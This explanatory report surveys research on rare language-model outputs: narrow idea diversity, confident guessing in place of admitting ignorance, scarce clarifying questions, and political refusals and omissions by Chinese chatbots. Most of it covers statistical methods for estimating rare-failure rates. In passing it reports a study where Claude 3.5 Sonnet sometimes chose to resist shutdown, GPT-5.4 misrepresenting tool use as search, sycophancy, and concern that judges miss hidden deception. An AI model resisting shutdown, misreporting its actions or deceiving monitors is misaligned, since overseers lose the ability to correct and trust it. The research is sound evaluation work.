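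Merging people's knowledge would not by itself make first ideas less varied. If a model merged everyone's knowledge without distortion, the probability of a first idea would be:

P(idea) = average over people of P(idea | person)

This is also the chance that a randomly chosen person would give the idea first. If a tenth of people would begin with a smart mirror, about a tenth of sessions would too, and 99 sessions would be as varied as 99 people. Something must therefore have concentrated the distribution on a few common ideas. Deng and colleagues also blame training on combined human ratings, and the effects of fine-tuning in the Olmo 3 models suggest that later training is a likely cause. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol was narrower still. Ten of its first ideas covered only 4.2 categories on average, and the minimum is three because each idea has one category of each of three types.

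Having GPT-4o answer as different people restored the spread, so the model could evidently produce a much wider range of ideas but had given many of them a low probability. The two totals of 208 overstate the match with people because they count only how many combinations appeared, and the model's combinations may have differed from the human ones. Each list also became a little narrower, probably because the model kept returning to the interests of the person it was imitating.

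*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. It compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that business students wrote in 2021, before chatbots were common. The average embedding similarity between ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4. Most of the gap remained after a model rewrote all the ideas, so style was not the main cause.

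Asking for one idea in each new session sharply reduced variety, this time with GPT-4o. This supports the view that a list looks varied because the earlier ideas are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. Combining ideas from four companies' models gave a variety score of 0.763 (higher means more varied), close to the students' 0.773. However, the most varied single model scored 0.756, so combining models added little over using that one alone. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts based on creativity methods such as brainstorming could make ideas more original, but the models' outputs still tended to be alike.

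The ideas that models miss are often less commercially attractive. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's product ideas than students' ideas, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40. The more a student's idea differed from the closest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to want it. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of novel and popular ideas, but students produced more that were novel and unpopular.

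Drawing more samples recovered many of the missing ideas. As Terwiesch and colleagues went from 100 to 1,000 AI ideas, coverage kept rising and almost reached the human level, which again suggests that ideas were missing mainly because they had low probability. Models still had difficulty producing some kinds of student ideas. They may be unable to produce them, but 1,000 samples are too few to rule out that these ideas are just very rare.

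## Admissions of ignorance, clarifying questions and politically restricted answers

Many chatbots guess when they could write "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model's confidence matches its accuracy, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

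### Scoring and guessing

Later training could replace these guesses with "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages that answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being correct scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

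They propose subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the instructions. The average score for a guess is then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t. With t at 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

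| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Guess at 60% confidence | Guess at 80% | Guess at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Developers try to raise models' test scores but do not train on them directly. RLVR does train on the score from an automatic check, and it can discourage admissions of ignorance if they score zero, the same as wrong answers. Suppose correct answers earn 1 point, and a model writes "I don't know" half the time and otherwise guesses, with a fifth of its guesses correct. Guesses earn 0.2 on average and the overall average is 0.1, so training makes guesses more common and admissions rarer. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead, guesses would earn −2.2 on average and training would make admissions more common. But a model that never admits ignorance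 in its samples could not learn to do so this way.

The penalty also works only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. Their argument shows that the scoring encourages guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current chatbots it causes.

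### Guessing rates in current models

Models differ greatly in how often they guess, even when they receive the same instructions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is:

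hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

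The test's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can estimate how three of these models answered.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

Per hundred questions, Opus gave about seven more correct answers than Carbon, but also about a dozen more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 60% as much harm as a correct one does good. Opus might be more useful to someone who checks every answer.

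Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accuracy had not fallen. A high rate therefore seems to depend at least partly on training choices and is not an unavoidable result of knowing more.

A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Its overall score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, because most models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. The grading has no category for a guess that the model labels as uncertain, although many users would find such a guess more helpful than a confident error or no answer.

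Some of the scoring has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. With those weights, a model with Carbon's results would gain from an extra guess only if its confidence were above a threshold slightly below 60%.

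### How often people and models ask for clarification

A test that accepts only answers also gives no credit for asking what a question means. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates that between 16% and over 50% of the questions in several widely used tests have no single interpretation without more context. A model has to guess what these questions mean to score on them.

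In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues compared people with GPT-3.5 in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections and had the model write its own version of each message by the teacher, supporter or persuader, given the preceding messages. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks whether she means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

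The table gives the percentage of messages that mainly asked for clarification, or that asked a follow-up question to learn more.

| Conversations | Clarification: people | Clarification: GPT-3.5 | Follow-up: people | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| English lessons | 3.8 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Persuasion | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

People seldom asked for clarification either, so a model that asked in every other message would be much further from human behaviour than GPT-3.5 was. In the persuasion conversations, the human rate is too low to establish any difference.

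Later models still rarely ask for clarification when a question looks complete. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60 and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, even the models that requested clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

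These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Most of the models labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements reflect a general tendency to use that label. The prompt for answers also instructed the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. The ten models were fairly old, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1.

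Models ask more often when something is plainly missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the person or thing that each question was about. Five models then asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, with each model's rate between 31.7% and 35.9%. They answered 98.3% of the complete questions. Models were less accurate when they guessed at the meaning. Among 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete one in 20.

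### What preference training does to questions

A rater who compares two single replies never sees the rest of the conversation, so a question can look like a failure to help. Shaikh and colleagues found some support for this in UltraFeedback, a preference-training dataset of judgements made by models. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones.

In a set of Llama models, training on human preferences reduced the combined rate of clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements by an average of 12.1% with DPO and by 7.0% with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. The models' agreement with people about when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge fell by about 40% with either method.

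The results for clarification alone are less clear. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0% of its messages, and the timing of both its follow-up and clarifying questions matched that of human questions less well. But its clarification rate rose only from 0.5 to 0.9%, which is well within the margin of error. Su and Cardie also blame rewards for the scarcity of clarifying questions, but they tested only finished models, so their study provides no new evidence about the effect of preference training.

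Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, follow-ups rose to 42.3% of its messages in the emotional support conversations, about 1.5 times the human rate. Clarifications rose from 0 to 1.2%, but their timing matched that of human clarifications no better than chance.

Training can work better than a general instruction. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for teaching agents when a question is worth asking. The trained agent asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test, and decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, clear and vague. A model can therefore learn to ask clarifying questions often without asking about everything.

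There are good reasons not to ask for clarification every time. If a question takes one minute of the user's time and a misunderstanding wastes five, a model that is 90% sure of the meaning should answer, because answering wastes only half a minute on average. At 70%, the average rises to a minute and a half, so asking is better. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of vague software requests, warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and can fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

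Models sometimes ask for too much clarification and sometimes for too little. In the long tasks of *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, a judge found too little clarification in 26% of such trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may cause failure, or both may just be more common on hard tasks.

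### Refusal, omission and framing

Political restrictions can also make an answer rare, sometimes by design. If a user asks how China's government controls the internet, a chatbot can refuse to answer, answer but leave out the Great Firewall (the system that blocks foreign websites), or mention the controls but describe them only as protection for the public. A count of refusals would miss the second and third kinds of reply.

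*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four models from China and five from the United States on 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in 100 separate conversations each. The models dated from 2023 and 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8%.

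Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short replies. This method agreed with human judgement over 90% of the time, but the list also included "I do not know", so an admission of ignorance would count as a refusal.

Omissions are harder to measure. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models generally gave shorter answers than the American models, which could reflect missing information or a difference in style. Pan and Xu therefore also counted answers that lacked the key facts altogether. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. An answer could still pass if it left out other facts. DeepSeek failed this check on about 22% of questions, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed on about 8%, which is within the GPT models' range.

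Some of the failures rejected the question, for instance by denying that official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject. One answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean. Still others were false. One model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors may be ordinary wrong guesses by a model trained on little text about the subject.

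*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* introduces a classifier for subtler signs of censorship. It distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and the paper reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. Such a classifier can detect that an answer resembles censored writing, but not whether a developer intended it to.

### Training text and deliberate restriction

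A model may leave out a protest because its developer trained it to, or because censors had already removed accounts of the protest from the web. Pan and Xu used three comparisons to separate these explanations.

The researchers first asked the same models the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, refusals should be much rarer in English. They were somewhat rarer, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence against censored text as the only cause, though a habit a model learns in one language can carry over to another.

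They then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people in China can discuss or look up. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with American models shrank. Censored training text might explain this pattern, because censors remove sensitive topics and leave the others. General differences in quality or in what customers want would not easily explain it.

The third comparison is between Chinese models released before and after August 2023, when rules took effect requiring companies to uphold "core socialist values" in their models' output and to pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules, refused least among the Chinese models. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

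Together, the comparisons make deliberate restriction likely, especially since the regulator says it requires this. Pan and Xu say they have not shown that the rules caused the refusals. Comparing a Chinese developer's base model with its finished chatbot would show more directly what later training adds. Even that would not isolate deliberate choices, because a developer can also restrict a model through the text used to train the base model. The regulator says BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during a 2025 campaign.

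Some restrictions may come from outside the model. In response to certain questions, Ernie Bot's website suggested changing the topic and erased the conversation, which looks like the work of a separate filter. Pan and Xu mostly studied replies through the developers' programming interfaces, so their refusal rates may understate how often ordinary users encounter refusals.

Intent is even less clear for American models that repeat Chinese state media from their training text. Fortune (2026) notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated these companies' models. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) reports that American models often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders but readily criticise democratic ones, though it is an AI-written summary and therefore weak evidence. Its claim would not contradict the low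 refusal rates in Pan and Xu's study, because asking a model to criticise someone is different from asking it what happened.

### Reasons for refusing and their costs

A developer can have sound reasons to restrict political answers. A chatbot that millions of people use could influence them by taking sides, so declining to endorse a candidate is defensible if the chatbot still explains what the candidates propose. Chinese developers also have to follow China's rules to offer a service there, and a restricted chatbot can still help its users with most other topics. These reasons do much less to justify withholding basic facts, such as who Liu Xiaobo was.

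Restrictions can also block answers to questions they weren't meant to cover. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would notice that refusal and could look elsewhere, but someone who had never heard of the Great Firewall would have no reason to notice that an answer about internet policy had left it out.

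## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

If a fact is missing from 1,000 sampled answers, the model may state it once in 400 answers or once in a billion. For a widely used chatbot, the difference matters. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, and the model answers a million queries a day. The expected number of such outputs is one a day, and the chance of at least one is:

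1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The output would appear on about 63% of days, and almost certainly within a week. At a probability of one in a billion, it would appear about once every three years.

### Samples with no events

If an output never appears in N samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability p is about 3/N, because at p = 3/N the chance of seeing no occurrences, (1 − p)^N, is about 5%. After a million samples without the output, its rate could still be three in a million, or three a day in the example above. A higher confidence level raises the limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 99% interval, so its limit for models that made no errors in a million runs is 5.3 in a million.

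Measuring a small rate takes more samples than setting a limit on it. The relative standard error is roughly:

relative error = 1 / √(N × p)

If an output has a probability of one in 100,000, ten million samples will contain it about 100 times, which gives an estimate with a relative error of about 10%. Reducing the error to 1% would take a billion samples.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

An output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because each prompt leads to it only occasionally. The overall rate combines both:

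overall rate = average over prompts of P(output | prompt)

A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the output, or that one prompt in 10,000 produces it every time. Someone who samples a single prompt repeatedly would eventually see the output in the first case, but probably never in the second.

Errors in simple arithmetic are often of the second kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions where the fraction was 2/7. In one of these, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

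### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws texts from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each text:

estimate = average over proposal samples of event × P_target(text) / P_proposal(text)

Here "event" is 1 if the text contains the event and 0 otherwise, and the target is the model under study.

Suppose the target gives a rare answer with probability 0.001 and an ordinary one with probability 0.999, and the proposal gives each with probability 0.5. Each rare answer has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 100 samples from the proposal are rare, the estimated probability of the rare answer is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Sampling the target directly would take about 100,000 answers to reach the same precision.

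With only two possible texts, a program could read the 0.001 directly from the model without sampling. The method is useful when an event covers too many texts to list, because the model gives the probability of each text but not the sum of those probabilities.

With a poor proposal, the estimates can be right on average even though almost none of them is close to the true probability. Suppose the event consists of two texts, each with a target probability of 0.0005, and the proposal gives the first a probability of 0.499 and the second only 0.001. About 90% of the time, 100 samples would miss the second text, and the estimate would be about 0.0005, half the true probability of 0.001. If the second text appeared once, its weight of 0.5 would raise the estimate to about 0.0055, more than five times too high.

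In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used a copy of the target model, altered to make the event more common, as their proposal. They tested this on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, they put 20 leading questions to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The questions included a request to agree that nine-to-five working is outdated and a question about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an imaginary animal.

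Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The direct estimates are themselves uncertain for rare events. An event with a probability of 0.001 appears about ten times in 10,000 samples, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 × 10^-12, which are too low to check with 10,000 samples.

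A proposal can be chosen without altering the model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small model trained on simple children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They multiplied the probability of each story by an exponential of its reading-difficulty score and rescaled. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum in reward training. To sample from it, a program cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change by a rule that favoured difficult text. Dorman and colleagues then combined samples from several strengths of this bias, a technique called umbrella sampling, to cover the range from typical stories to very unusual ones.

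Importance sampling also works on prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues started with random versions of each mathematics problem, found which names and numbers were common in the versions the model got wrong, and made those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they estimated the error rate from the resulting prompts. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but the gain was usually much smaller and sometimes zero.

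The gain of 156 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, where a wrong majority vote of 16 answers counted as an error. With votes of four answers, the gain on the same problem was only 1.06. Larger votes remove occasional errors but leave those that the same inputs cause repeatedly, which are the ones a better choice of prompts can find.

### Extrapolation from internal activations

Importance sampling still requires finding examples of the rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to avoid this by using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

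Their main method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the hidden state just before the output layer for n prompts. It splits each hidden state into two parts, one along a direction that favours the rare token and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial states, and counts how many of them would produce the token.

As a simplified example, suppose a token appears only when both parts strongly favour it, and each part does so for 10 of 1,000 sampled prompts. The sample may well contain no prompt where both do. Combining the parts gives an estimate of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This is correct if the two parts are independent, but too low if both tend to favour the token on the same prompts.

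Wu and Hilton tested the method on models with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most likely token. The prompts were random tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. For each distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They estimated these rates from about 4.3 billion direct samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would almost always have found nothing.

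Both importance sampling methods beat extrapolation, which beat direct sampling. The method that changed each token of the prompt independently did best on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for how tokens interact did better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation when finding an example is nearly impossible. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Real language models are harder to analyze this way, and the tests covered only single tokens from very small ones.

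### Splitting a rare event into more common ones

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones, each defined among the cases that reached the previous level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the steps to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens were:

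P(6,000) = P(492) × P(1,022 | 492) × P(2,243 | 1,022) × P(6,000 | 2,243)

≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

Each number in brackets is a minimum length. The procedure begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that got the longest answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts and keeps a change only if the new answer is still long enough. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate above took 3,700 answers. The same number of direct samples would contain, on average, fewer than one answer that long.

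This method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on models whose weights are private. Importance sampling with an altered model requires the weights. Even calculating a text's probability, which is simpler, requires token probabilities that many commercial services do not provide.

The prompts in these tests were random strings of tokens that a small second model helped generate. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often real users would get such answers. Changing the second model could greatly change an estimate. For one Nvidia model, the estimated rate of answers over 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. The average estimates matched direct sampling within the margin of error in four comparisons, but the researchers do not claim that they are accurate for much rarer events.

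An estimator can also be right on average but unreliable in a single run. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) compares several methods on a story prompt beginning "Ben and Tom are friends", for which direct sampling gave the rare event a probability of 9.06 × 10^-5. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers texts towards the event as they are written, gave estimates of 1.54 × 10^-4 ± 5.23 × 10^-4 and returned zero 7.5% of the time.

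### Forecasting from the most extreme prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n:

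−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10^-4 chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^-3 chance. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

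| Prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.02 |

One of their tests used system prompts, the instructions that set up a chatbot for a particular job. They generated 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with an option such as resisting being shut down. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an option across as many as 90,000 system prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

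The method's advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt makes the model prefer the bad option. Its average error rose to 0.14 in these cases, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Forecasts from ten cases also depend on which prompts happened to be sampled, and Jones and colleagues did not test extrapolation beyond a thousandfold increase.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. When Angell and colleagues made harmless changes to the wording of requests that models usually refuse, the estimated probability of compliance sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

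### Scoring estimates of small probabilities

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to compare these methods. If the true probability is one in a billion, estimates of zero and one in a million both have tiny squared errors, although one claims the event is impossible and the other makes it a thousand times too common. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate:

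loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate q, so a tenfold error counts the same however rare the output is. It also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. But it is infinite when q is zero, as many estimates are. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

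Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ from p to q of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. Before weighting, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. The weight in front makes errors comparable across levels of rarity. An α of 0 gives squared error, and an α of 2 with ε at 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the losses for three errors when ε is a thousandth of p.

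| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 59 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 993 |

With an α of 0, a method that always returned zero would score far better than one whose estimates were ten times too high, so it would be dangerous to choose a safety test this way.

The best method also depended on the choice of loss. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to activations, moving step by step towards states where the rare token has the highest score. On Wu and Hilton's test with α set to 1.5, splitting beat extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. With α set to 2, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A developer who fears missing a failure might reasonably prefer extrapolation, while one with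 limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer splitting.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tested a more direct approach that makes the prompts as realistic as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models.

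When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. Forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed.

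The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error across all 20 kinds of behavior would have been about 2.5-fold, so realistic prompts alone were not enough for accurate forecasts.

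Researchers outside the company can use public conversations, but the forecasts are somewhat less accurate. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

Direct sampling is also likely to miss the rarest failures. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. Oversampling would still miss failures that arise only from new features or new uses, because no earlier conversation contains them.

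### Errors by the judge

A simple program can check an answer's length, readability or arithmetic. For less clear-cut behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, Angell et al. and Williams et al. both used another language model as a judge to detect the behaviour in answers. When the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000, and the behaviour occurs in one answer in 100,000. Among 100,000 answers, the judge would flag about 100 ordinary ones and one real case, so the estimate would be about 100 times too high.

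In importance sampling, a single mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the two-answer example, an ordinary answer has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, while a rare one has a weight of 0.002. If the judge wrongly flagged one ordinary answer among 100 samples, the estimate would rise from 0.001 to about 0.021.

People can remove false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but they cannot find missed cases without reading answers that the judge passed. Missed cases are a particular concern for deception because judges often infer the model's intent from its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If the judge missed deceptive answers, the estimate would be too low, however many answers the researchers sampled.

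## Correcting skews when text is generated

If a model rarely gives a particular good answer, its users may not have to retrain it. They can change how the program draws tokens, reword the prompt, or combine several models. Any of these can make the outputs more varied, but the new outputs may be good answers, nonsense, or the same idea in other words.

### Why a higher temperature also raises nonsense

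Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9, nine other good tokens 0.01 each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens one in a million each. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other good tokens | 10,000 nonsensical tokens |
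|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

As the temperature rises, the neglected good tokens become more likely at first, but then less likely as probability shifts to the nonsensical tokens, which are far more numerous. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If every step had the same probabilities as this one, a 20-token answer would be free of nonsense 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 18% of the time at 1.2.

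*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. The paper proves that, for a simplified language, precision falls as the temperature rises, and that beyond some temperature recall falls too. Recall often rises before that point, as it does for the nine good tokens in the table, but eventually falls below its level at a temperature of 1.

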